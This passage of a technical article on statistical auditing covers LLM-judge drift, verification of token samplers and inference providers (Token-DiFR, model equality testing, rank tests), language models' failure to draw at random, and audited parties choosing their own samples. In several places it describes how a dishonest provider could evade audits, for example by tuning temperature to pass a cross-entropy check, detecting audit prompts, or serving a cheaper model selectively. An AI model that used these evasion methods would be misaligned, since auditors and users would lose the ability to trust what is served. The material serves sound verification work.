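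Attributing a change to the right component is a separate problem. The stricter prompt is the best test of this because it lowered most of the scores, so it could also trigger the main test. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 chatbot runs, and in all 120 runs when Li repeated the experiment on ratings of summaries. With a waiting period of 50, it was correct in 91 of the 120 chatbot runs. The new model was an easier case because it raised scores, and the main test detects only falls.

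In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse. The rule still attributes the fault to the judge, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The developer therefore has to fix the judge and then check the product again.

The anchor test must also be fast enough to detect a change in the judge before the main test raises an alarm. With only 50 anchors, scored after every twentieth item, it was usually too slow. In an experiment with a large artificial shift in the judge, the method therefore attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

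Like the other betting tests, this one requires the correct average given the past. Li measures the average gap at the start by scoring every anchor once, and treats the result as exact. That holds for a judge that always gives the same answer the same score, but judges often vary between identical runs. A single pass therefore leaves some error in the starting average, and an e-process that runs long enough will eventually flag that error as a change. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces the problem. Developers also need to renew the human ratings if their standards change. A test that pools all topics may miss a judge that has become stricter on only one, such as coding.

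## Checking the token sampler of a language model

In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the affected models, and the linked technical account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes three separate faults. A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers. A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. A compiler bug made the token sampler drop the most likely token at some steps.

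The compiler bug was hard to pin down. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens also returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this second problem until engineers removed the workaround on 26 August. After that, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

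Anthropic's benchmarks missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A score on 400 questions is also too noisy to reveal a small fault. But the sampler makes a draw for every token, so if the 400 answers average 500 tokens each, the same run gives a tester 200,000 draws to check directly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who noticed that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its outputs. A statistical test on those outputs could give a pass or fail result.

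### How the sampler picks a token

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a *logit*. To get probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Huyen (2024) gives the example of a model completing "My favorite color is", with a 50 percent chance of "green" and a 30 percent chance of "red". Suppose "blue" has the remaining 20 percent.

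The sampler divides the logits by the temperature before this conversion. At a temperature of 0.5, green rises to 66 percent and blue falls to 11. At a temperature of 2, green, red and blue are closer together, at 42, 32 and 26 percent. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With the original probabilities, either a top-k of 2 or a top-p of 0.75 would remove blue, leaving green with 62.5 percent and red with 37.5.

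Most modern serving software then makes the pick with the *Gumbel-max* method. It adds a random number to each logit and chooses the token with the highest sum. Here is one such draw at temperature 1, without cut-offs:

| Token | Probability | Logit | Random noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.18 | −0.88 |
| red | 0.30 | −1.20 | +0.92 | −0.29 |
| blue | 0.20 | −1.61 | +0.11 | −1.50 |

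The software picks red this time. Over many draws, it picks each token in proportion to its probability because of how the noise is distributed. To generate the noise for each token, the software draws a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and takes minus its logarithm. Adding the noise to the logits and picking the highest sum is the same as dividing each token's waiting time by its probability and picking the shortest. The divided times have exponential distributions with rates of 0.5 for green, 0.3 for red and 0.2 for blue, and each token's chance of having the shortest time is proportional to its rate.

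The sampler works like a die with a face for every token (128,256 in Llama 3), except that the model changes the probabilities of the faces before each roll. After "green", for example, a full stop might have probability 0.9. A tester therefore can't compare the token counts from a whole run with one fixed set of probabilities, the way Pearson did with Weldon's dice.

### Comparing picks with stated probabilities

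The tester can compare each pick with the probabilities that applied at that step. The simplest version follows only the most likely token. Let *p* be its probability at a given step, after temperature and cut-offs. If the sampler is sound, it should choose the top token about Σ*p* times in total, so the tester calculates

*z* = (number of times the top token was chosen − Σ*p*) / √(Σ*p*(1 − *p*))

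and raises an alarm if *z* is more than 3 or less than −3. Each pick affects the later text and so the later probabilities, but this doesn't spoil the test. Given everything before it, each step's deviation averages zero, which is the conditional validity that e-processes also rely on, and the variances of the steps simply add up.

Suppose *p* is 0.7 at every step and a fault drops the top token in 1 percent of steps. The sampler then chooses the top token 69.3 percent of the time. In 63,000 tokens, the expected count is 44,100 with a standard error of 115. The faulty sampler falls short by 441 on average, or 3.8 standard errors, so the test has a power of about 80 percent. Detecting a fault in 0.1 percent of steps with the same power would take a hundred times as many tokens.

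In real text the probabilities vary, which reduces the number of tokens the test needs. If *p* is 1.0 at half the steps and 0.4 at the other half, it still averages 0.7, but the picks vary less and about 36,000 tokens are enough. The steps where the model is almost certain are the most informative. With no cut-offs and a *p* of 0.999, a sound sampler should miss the top token about once in 1,000 steps, and the faulty one about 11 times. A test that uses only such steps and rejects the sampler after six or more misses in 1,000 has 96 percent power and a false-alarm rate of 0.06 percent.

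A betting test automatically puts more weight on these steps. The gambler bets that the top token's probability is 0.99*p* instead of *p*. A miss multiplies their money by only 1.02 when *p* is 0.7, but by 11 when *p* is 0.999. If the fault is present, the e-process takes about 26,000 steps to reach 20 when *p* is 0.7, and about 180 when *p* is 0.999.

Counting top tokens can't reveal a fault that affects only the other tokens. To test the whole distribution, the tester can lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. In the colour example, green covers 0 to 0.5, red 0.5 to 0.8 and blue 0.8 to 1. When the sampler picks red, the tester marks a random point between 0.5 and 0.8. If the sampler is sound, the marks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, even when the probabilities change from step to step. The tester can therefore divide the line into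 ten equal parts, count the marks in each and run an ordinary chi-square test.

Even ten parts are too coarse to reveal some faults. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, found that waiting times stored as 32-bit numbers never fell below about 6 in 100 million. A very unlikely token can win the race only with a shorter time than that. In their test, 262,144 unlikely tokens competed 100,000 times against one likely token and should have won about 33 times in total. They won 32 times with 64-bit noise but never with 32-bit noise. The chance of a sound sampler producing no wins is about six in a quadrillion. The fault hardly matters for ordinary text, since each of those tokens had a probability of about one in a billion. But anyone who uses sampling to estimate how often a model does something extremely rare would need to test separately how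 the sampler handles very unlikely tokens.

Draws can also fail to be independent even when each has the right probabilities. For one type of AMD chip, vLLM generates a single set of noise and uses it for every request in the batch, provided that no request has its own seed and there are no cut-offs. If an evaluator sends 16 copies of a question and they run in step, all 16 get the same noise and, apart from rounding, the same answer. The log then shows 16 draws, but the tester effectively has one, as happens when parallel workers share a seed.

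### When the stated probabilities are wrong

All these tests depend on the log holding the right probabilities. By default, vLLM records them before it applies penalties, temperature or cut-offs. At a temperature of 0.5, a tester who relied on the recorded probabilities would see the token "green" picked 66 percent of the time instead of the expected 50 percent, and would wrongly report a serious bias. The tester first has to apply the intended settings to the recorded probabilities, which requires the full list of candidates, or at least enough of it to calculate the new total.

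Recording the probabilities after the cut-offs can instead hide bugs in the cut-offs. If a bug in the top-k step removes the most likely token, the log may show the second most likely as the top one, with a higher probability, and the picks would match the log. The misconfiguration at Anthropic would also pass the test if the log held the corrupted probabilities and the sampler drew correctly from them.

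To find such faults, the tester needs probabilities or text from a source without those faults, usually a trusted copy of the model. Comparing two copies is difficult because even sound copies don't agree exactly.

### Why identical runs differ

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same input 1,000 times. Even with greedy decoding (temperature zero), the model produced 80 different outputs.

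The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up billions of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and which parts have room can depend on other people's requests.

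These differences rarely swap the top two tokens. When they do, the model continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may be completely different.

Engineers can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware by making the order of additions independent of the batch. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, November 2026) reports doing this on Google's TPU chips, where the same weights had given a token slightly different probabilities during sampling and training. With exact agreement, a verifier can rerun the model and require identical results. But many providers use several kinds of chip and their own software, so most verifiers have to tolerate some disagreement.

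The null hypothesis then becomes that the provider's output differs from the reference by no more than acceptable hardware differences would cause. A test that doesn't allow for these differences will raise false alarms once the sample is large. Suppose rounding makes the top token's average probability 0.1 percentage points lower on the provider's chips than on the tester's. With 63,000 tokens, the standard error in the example above is 0.18 points, so the difference hardly affects the test. With 10 million tokens, the standard error falls to 0.014 points, and the test will reject an honest provider. The tester should therefore run the model on every setup they consider acceptable and set the alarm threshold from the spread of those results.

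### Comparing two sets of completions

Many users see only the text that a provider returns. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this case as a two-sample test. The tester collects completions from the provider and from a reference, and checks whether both could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model. If the model's weights are secret, it can be earlier output from the same provider, but then the test shows only whether something has changed.

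A chi-square test on whole completions would be hopeless, because there are far more possible completions than anyone could sample. Counting exact repeats, which worked for a benchmark of 10,000 questions, also fails when no completion ever occurs twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin instead measure how similar two completions are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They then calculate

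average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the provider's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

using only pairs that answer the same prompt. This is an estimate of the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between distributions. Suppose pairs within each sample agree at 12 of 50 positions on average and pairs across the samples agree at only 10. The result is 12 + 12 − 20, or 4, while samples from the same distribution would give about 0. For the p-value, the tester can use a permutation test that shuffles completions between the two samples or, if a reference model is available, draw fresh pairs of samples from it.

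In the simulations, each test used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with up to 50 tokens per completion and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With an average of ten completions per prompt, the median power was 77.4 percent across watermarked models and *quantised* ones, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model, but this may not matter to many users, since the difference is close to the rounding they have to accept anyway.

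The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (each a provider's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 31 faithful endpoints would produce one or two flags. Some of the 11 were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been.

Quantisation, a watermark, a wrong temperature and a broken sampler can all trigger a flag, so a flag does not identify the fault. The test could also miss a rare fault, because the simulated distortions changed the probabilities throughout the text and a test of this size uses only about 12,500 tokens from the provider. A fault that drops one token in a hundred would be much harder to detect than a change of weights.

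The comparison is easier when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance to AI agents by giving them standard situations and recording which tool they choose. Each situation has a short list of options, so exact matches are common and the test can detect any difference in the choices, given enough samples. Providers do differ in tool use. Karvonen and colleagues mention tests of Kimi K2 in which some vendors' tool calls were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference.

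### Ranking completions against a reference model

Sending the same prompt ten times could alert a dishonest provider to the audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, describes a test that needs only one completion per prompt from the provider. The tester generates many more, typically 100, on their own copy of the model. They then rank the tokens in each completion by how probable that copy considers them, and score the completion using the logarithms of those ranks. The most likely token scores 0, the second 0.69 and the tenth 2.3.

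If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, its completion comes from the same distribution as the other 100. When the tester sorts all the scores and breaks ties at random, the provider's completion is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places. Over many prompts, its places should therefore be evenly spread. If a sampler keeps dropping the most likely token, its completions will land among the highest scores too often. This method works like marking points on a line from 0 to 1, except that the tester finds each position by simulation and needs no probabilities from the provider.

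The tester needs the model's weights, so the test works only on open models. It also takes computing time, because the tester must generate 100 completions for each one they check. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test does not reliably distinguish 8-bit quantised models from the originals. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the test against a provider that knows exactly how it works. They suggest that such a provider could use the real model for the prompts most likely to give unusual ranks and a cheaper model for the rest.

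### Recomputing tokens from the seed

The methods above test whether the provider's text is a plausible draw, while Karvonen and colleagues check whether it is the particular draw that the seed should have produced. In their method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the verifier agree on a seed, which fixes the noise in the Gumbel-max draw. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same noise and works out which token should have been chosen at each step. The verifier always continues from the provider's own text, so one early mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. This is also more efficient than generating an answer, because the software can process all the tokens at once.

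When the tokens differ, the score for that step is the gap between their sums. In the colour example, the provider should have returned red, with a sum of −0.29, so if it returned green, with −0.88, the gap is 0.59. Rounding errors in an honest run can reverse the order only when two tokens are almost tied, so they produce small gaps, while a wrong seed or a broken sampler produces large ones. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the scores over a batch of tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

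In experiments with three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. With so few honest mismatches, a small fault is easier to detect. When the top token has probability 0.7, the sampler that drops it in 1 percent of steps adds 0.7 percentage points to the mismatch rate, because the seed would have selected that token in 70 percent of those steps. If honest mismatches hold steady at 2 percent, counting mismatches gives 80 percent power with about 6,000 tokens, a tenth of the number required for the top-token count. Using the size of the gaps should reduce this number further.

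Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a faulty batch scores worse than a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the text in 8-bit form, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Results were weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of hardware. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between two types of Nvidia chip widened the range of normal scores too much for the average gap to reliably reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The average gap also failed to detect a simulated bug that, for 1 percent of tokens, chose between the two most likely options with equal probability. When the verifier used the same setup as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest wrong setting. Giving more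 weight to rare, large gaps also restored good performance on the mixed hardware, because a bug that affects one token in a hundred barely changes the average.

Deciding which runs count as honest is partly a matter of judgement. One widely used program, from Hugging Face, produced gaps on Qwen3-30B-A3B about as large as those from the 8-bit working memory, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main baseline. If they had counted it as honest, they would have had to accept the 8-bit version as well.

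They also showed how a cheater could beat a simpler check that uses no seed. This check measures *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the chosen tokens' probabilities, which rises when a sampler picks unlikely tokens. A provider running a quantised model can adjust the temperature until this average matches the reference, and the check then does little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model, because matching the average doesn't make the individual tokens match. A provider that deliberately altered its random number generator would have the same problem, because the verifier generates the noise independently.

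| Method | What the provider supplies | What the tester needs | Typical amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token count | Tokens and their probabilities | The intended sampler settings | About 63,000 tokens for a 1% fault |
| Model Equality Testing | Text, several completions per prompt | A sample from a trusted copy, or from the provider at an earlier date | 250 completions of up to 50 tokens |
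| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, one completion per prompt | The model's weights | 100 reference completions for each one checked |
| Token-DiFR | Tokens, the seed and the sampling method | The model's weights | 300 tokens for 4-bit quantisation; up to 5,000 for subtler changes |

Outsiders can't use Token-DiFR on a model with secret weights, but its developer can use it internally. A company such as Anthropic could replay a small random share of its traffic on trusted hardware and look for large gaps, though this wouldn't reveal a bug that the trusted copy shares.

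A verifier who doesn't have the sampler's random seeds can still ask an open model's provider for greedy answers and check that each token was the most likely one. This check finds many honest mistakes, but it doesn't test the random part of the sampler. A dishonest provider could also run the full model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

Asking for a seed can also change which code is tested. On Nvidia chips, vLLM normally uses a fast sampling library when a request has a top-k or top-p cut-off and the library supports the chip. That library can't handle a separate seed for each request, so vLLM switches to slower code whenever a request supplies one. It also switches if the server is set to report probabilities after the cut-offs. A verifier who relies on seeds or on these reported probabilities may pass code that ordinary users never run. To cover the fast code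 as well, they would need to test unseeded requests, using the text alone or probabilities that they recompute themselves.

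## Language models asked to choose at random

The checks in the last section compare a sampler's picks with the model's probabilities, but they can't show whether those probabilities suit the task. Suppose an evaluator asks Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, for a random whole number between 1 and 30. The model gives 17 a probability of 99.7 percent. A sampler that works correctly will return 17 about 997 times in 1,000 and pass those checks. A chi-square test will still reject the hypothesis that all 30 numbers are equally likely within a few draws, because the bias is in the model's probabilities.

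Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated this figure without drawing samples. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell it by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the probability of 1 would include answers such as 17. The sampler's settings contributed little to the unevenness. Cutting off unlikely tokens with a top-p of 0.95 increased the total variation distance from equal chances by a median of 0.035.

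A *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, is often much closer to an even distribution. *Instruction tuning*, the further training that makes a model answer requests, increased the distance from even in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari compared. For Gemma-3-4b, the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum of 0.967 for 30 numbers. The most common number varied between models, but the rarely chosen numbers were similar. Tuned models almost never returned the lowest or highest number in the range, and with a range of 1 to 100 they also avoided multiples of ten. An evaluator who used such a model to pick from 100 numbered questions would hardly ever test questions 1, 10, 20 or 100.

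A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, but often not enough. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78 percent of the calls. When they told it to return A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent, it returned A every time. For some of their tasks, the logits of the top two tokens were more than 14 apart. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, a gap of 14 still makes the first token about 1,100 times as likely as the second. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, which would also make many irrelevant tokens likely.

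### Test questions, cases and prompts

Evaluators increasingly use language models to write test questions, and the model then chooses which letter marks the correct answer. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, had six models write 1,000 four-option medical questions each. The prompt asked for correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Each question came from a separate call, so the model couldn't see the other 999 and balance the letters. To follow the prompt, it had to pick a letter at random each time.

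Six language models wrote medical multiple-choice questions, and all six failed a chi-square test for even placement of the correct answer, with p-values below 0.001. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6 percent of its questions and at A in 4.5 percent. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8 percent and at D in 5.5 percent. Someone who knew no medicine could score about 55 percent on the GPT-OSS-120B questions by always answering C. A chi-square test can detect a bias that large with 80 percent power using only about 20 questions.

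A model may also choose which cases to check. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70.0 percent of the time, B 29.7 percent, A 0.2 percent and D 0.1 percent. An attacker who noticed this and always targeted D would succeed 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the draws were fair. With the same shares across the four subject pools in the running example, 400 picks would include about 280 from one pool, 119 from another and one from the other two combined. An audited party that knew which model was picking the cases would know which ones to prepare for.

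Language models also miss target shares when they write "random" prompts for image models. Zhao, Du and Wang asked the same six models for descriptions of a person in a coat, with target shares for gender, ethnicity and coat colour. Llama-3.3-70B made 96 percent of the coats green, though the prompt called for seven equally common colours. Llama-4-Scout described women 97 percent of the time instead of 50.5 percent, and GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, though the target was 20 percent. Testing an image model on these prompts would measure its performance on a different population from the one the evaluators planned.

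### Separate calls and single lists

Zhao and colleagues also tested eleven models on 15 named probability distributions, such as the bell curve and a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The models were the six above plus GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma-3-27B, Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small-3.2. Each produced 1,000 numbers per distribution in separate calls and another 1,000 as a list in a single response.

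Zhao and colleagues used a chi-square test for distributions over whole numbers. For continuous distributions, they used the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which needs no categories. It compares the share of the model's numbers below each value with the expected share, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two. In this experiment, the expected shares came from 1,000 numbers drawn by standard software. Each test had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

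In separate calls, ten of the eleven models failed on all 15 distributions, and Llama-4-Scout passed only on the 70 percent coin. Seven of the other models missed that coin's target by about 30 percentage points, as a model would if it always gave the more likely side. The models did somewhat better when they produced lists. GPT-4o passed on six distributions, and the median model passed on one.

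Models can show this improvement in lists without drawing any better, because each number depends on the ones before it and a model can make up for a shortage of low numbers by writing more of them. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could produce lists of digits with roughly even counts, but some lists repeated the same values every ten places, so anyone who saw the start could predict much of the rest. The first values in each list were also biased across many lists.

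The usual p-values assume independent draws, so when the picks come from a single list, a pass shows only that the overall proportions look right. That may be enough for an evaluator who wants a balanced set of topics, but not for one who wants unpredictable picks. Separate calls with no shared context are much closer to i.i.d., which makes the test valid, but the draws still come from the wrong distribution. Making more calls measures this bias more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

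### Coins and PINs in different languages

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models to toss a fair coin 50 times in each of four languages. The models were GPT 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Doubao Seed 1.6, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, all with reasoning switched off.

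A fair coin tossed 50 times gives at most 17 or at least 33 heads about 3 percent of the time. Of the 28 combinations of model and language, 21 were at least that uneven, compared with about one expected from fair coins. The favored side also sometimes changed with the language. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave heads 32 percent of the time in English and 74 percent in Chinese, and Grok 4 Fast gave heads 34 percent of the time in English and 72 percent in Spanish. GPT 5.1 would have passed a test in Chinese, with 54 percent heads, but in Spanish it gave one side 98 percent of the time. A tester therefore needs to use the same language as the evaluation, and preferably the exact prompt.

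Zheng and colleagues ran two further tasks in English and Chinese. When asked for a whole number from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same number in all 50 calls within each language. Kimi K2.5 varied its answers in English but always gave the same number in Chinese.

The other task was to pick a four-digit PIN. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept repeating PINs, while Zheng and colleagues describe most of the other models as almost perfectly uniform. Fifty draws are too few to show that with 10,000 possible PINs. A model that only ever used 1,000 of them would still produce 50 different PINs in about 29 percent of 50-draw runs.

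Reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Gu and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro reason before picking a digit from 0 to 9, and both failed a chi-square test on 1,024 calls by a very wide margin. Newer models may do better or worse. Biases this large show up within a few dozen calls, so evaluators can easily test whichever model they plan to use.

### Strings as seeds

A model that can't draw a number at random might still be able to write a random string that a program, or the model itself, could use as a seed. Guo, Lv and colleagues tested this with six models in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026). Each model wrote 1,000 strings of 16 characters, choosing from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard.

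| Model | Different characters used, out of 95 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 0.118 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95 | 0.121 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 58 | 0.158 |
| Grok-4.20 | 82 | 0.197 |

Every model failed the test of uniformity. The test treated the 16,000 characters from each model as independent, although characters in the same string affect each other. But every model still fails if each string counts as only one draw. In that case, fair draws would exceed a statistic of 0.043 about 5 percent of the time, and the lowest statistic in the table is nearly twice that threshold.

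Uneven character frequencies matter less if the string seeds a good pseudorandom generator, because slightly different seeds give unrelated numbers. Repeated strings are worse, since identical seeds give identical draws. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B began many strings with the same eight characters, K7mP9xQ2. Gu and colleagues also found that models asked to supply their own seeds repeatedly chose certain values.

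### Which remedies work

Rewording the prompt does little to reduce the bias. Jang and colleagues tried seven changes to the prompt with GPT-4o, including a warning about the bias, worked examples and a step-by-step sampling algorithm. The average total variation distance from the requested distribution was 0.52 with the plain prompt and between 0.43 and 0.52 with the changes. The sampling algorithm failed because its first step required the model to generate a random number.

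Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, had more success by telling the model to write a random string and then use it to make the choice, for example by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. Summing many characters can even out their individual biases if the strings vary enough. Across five models and five tasks with two to nine options each, the method reduced the error in 24 of 25 combinations, usually by more than 80 percent. The exception was QwQ-32B on a fair coin, where the error was already small.

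Guo and colleagues found the method less reliable for continuous distributions, for which Misaki and Akiba had not designed it, and it sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. Guo and colleagues propose having the model write two strings, shuffle each, and compare them character by character. Each comparison gives a 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise, and these bits form a number between 0 and 1. If both strings favour the same characters, neither should have the higher code more often. Ties count as 0, which adds a small bias. With only 29 characters in use, at least one comparison in 29 would be a tie on average, so ones would make up at most 48.3 percent of the results.

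The argument requires the two strings to be independent, but the model writes the second with the first in view. Guo and colleagues measured what this costs by replacing the model's strings with strings from Python's random number generator. Here are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, in batches of 200 numbers:

| Source of randomness | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, uniform distribution | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, exponential distribution |
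|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly for a number | 0.717 | 0.595 |
| One string written by the model | 0.241 | 0.373 |
| Two strings written by the model and compared | 0.141 | 0.121 |
| Two strings from Python, compared by a program | 0.055 | 0.049 |

Fair batches of this size average about 0.06 and exceed 0.096 only 5 percent of the time. Python's strings gave the lowest statistic for all five models in the comparison. The models also made mistakes when comparing their own strings. Claude Opus 4.6 got the whole comparison right in 69 to 84 percent of its responses, depending on the distribution, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so in fewer than a quarter. An auditor who recalculated MiniMax-M2.5's results from its strings would usually get a different answer.

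The two-string method spread correct answers almost evenly across the four positions. Qwen3.5-9B put the correct answer at C in 63.9 percent of questions when asked directly and in 37.6 percent with one string. With two strings, the shares for A to D were 26.2, 25.0, 24.7 and 24.1 percent over 1,000 questions. The chi-square statistic is 0.94, well within the range expected by chance. Guo and colleagues tested this use of the method on only one model, and the model has to write and compare two strings for every question. The pipeline could instead have the model write the four options and then shuffle them with ordinary code, as Epoch AI's GPQA code does.

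Letting the model run the code itself brings back some of the risk. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python environment, the models called a standard random function without setting a seed. The environment apparently started from the same state each time, so separate calls returned the same value. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the seeding line. Calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers.

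It is safer for the pipeline to make the draw and give the model the result. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked Qwen3 models to convert it into a digit from 0 to 9. The versions with 4 billion parameters or more all passed the chi-square test with the same p-value, 0.23, presumably because they had correctly converted the same supplied numbers. For a description of a person in a coat, the code could draw the colour and write it into the prompt. Logging both the colour drawn and the colour in the finished description would show whether the model had followed the instruction.

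When evaluators want the model to estimate probabilities they don't know, one call can still supply the probabilities and a program can make the draws. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out a distribution they had specified, instead of sampling from it, the average error fell to 0.03. Estimating an unknown distribution is harder. On 100 opinion-survey questions, the model's stated distributions differed from the real answers by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.46 when the model was asked to play 100 different respondents and their answers were counted.

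### Identifying a model by its random output

These biases are regular enough to help identify which model configuration produced a sequence. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, asked 25 open models for random sequences of two symbols, such as "car" and "sun". They created 237 configurations by varying the temperature, system prompt and numerical precision, and by adding versions with their safety training removed. A classifier trained on 57 statistics of the sequences, many of them from a standard suite of randomness tests, identified the right configuration from 32 responses 77 percent of the time, compared with less than half a percent for guessing.

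The method works because the sampler has little influence on these sequences. In most steps, one symbol was more than twice as probable as the other, so the model's weights and settings largely determined the pattern. An auditor could use the method to check whether a provider is still serving the configuration that passed an earlier audit, without access to the weights or token probabilities.

The method is much weaker on configurations that the classifier has never seen. When Richardeau and colleagues left 10 percent of the configurations out of the training data, the method flagged 41 percent of the samples from them as unknown, and only 23 percent of its flags were correct. Richardeau and colleagues also assume that the provider isn't trying to fool the test. A provider could recognise the request and answer it with a real random number generator, but the sequences would then be suspiciously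 random for a language model.

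## Samples chosen by the party under audit

Auditors can't always get the full data, because transcripts may contain users' private conversations and a secret benchmark loses its value if its questions leak. The audited party may instead hand over a sample and state that it is random. The auditor then has to judge a draw already made by the party with the most to lose from a bad result.

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, asked whether an outsider could detect a dishonestly chosen sample. They imagined a company that publishes part of its data, along with its model's decisions, so that anyone can check whether the model treats men and women alike. They concluded that a dishonest sample is very difficult to detect if the company chooses it carefully. Most later experiments also concern fairness audits, but the same statistics apply to a sample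 of test questions or transcripts.

### Comparing a sample with the full set

To check that a sample is representative, the auditor must know something about the full set it came from. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of questions at four difficulty levels, from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest), and the audited party supplies 100 questions. A sample skewed toward easy questions might have 40, 30, 20 and 10 at the four levels, and one skewed toward both extremes might have 40, 10, 10 and 40.

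| Test | What the auditor needs from the full set | Easy-heavy sample | Sample of extremes | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | Each category's share | 20 | 36 | 7.8 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The distribution of one number | 0.20 | 0.15 | About 0.11 |
| Wald | The mean and standard deviation of one number | −4.5 | 0 | ±1.96 |
| Wasserstein | All items' features, and a distance between items | 0.50 | 0.30 | About 0.22 |
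| Maximum mean discrepancy, squared | All items' features, and a measure of similarity | 0.05 | 0.09 | About 0.02 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for the easy-heavy sample is 0.20, because 70 percent of its questions are at level 1 or 2, compared with 50 percent of the benchmark.

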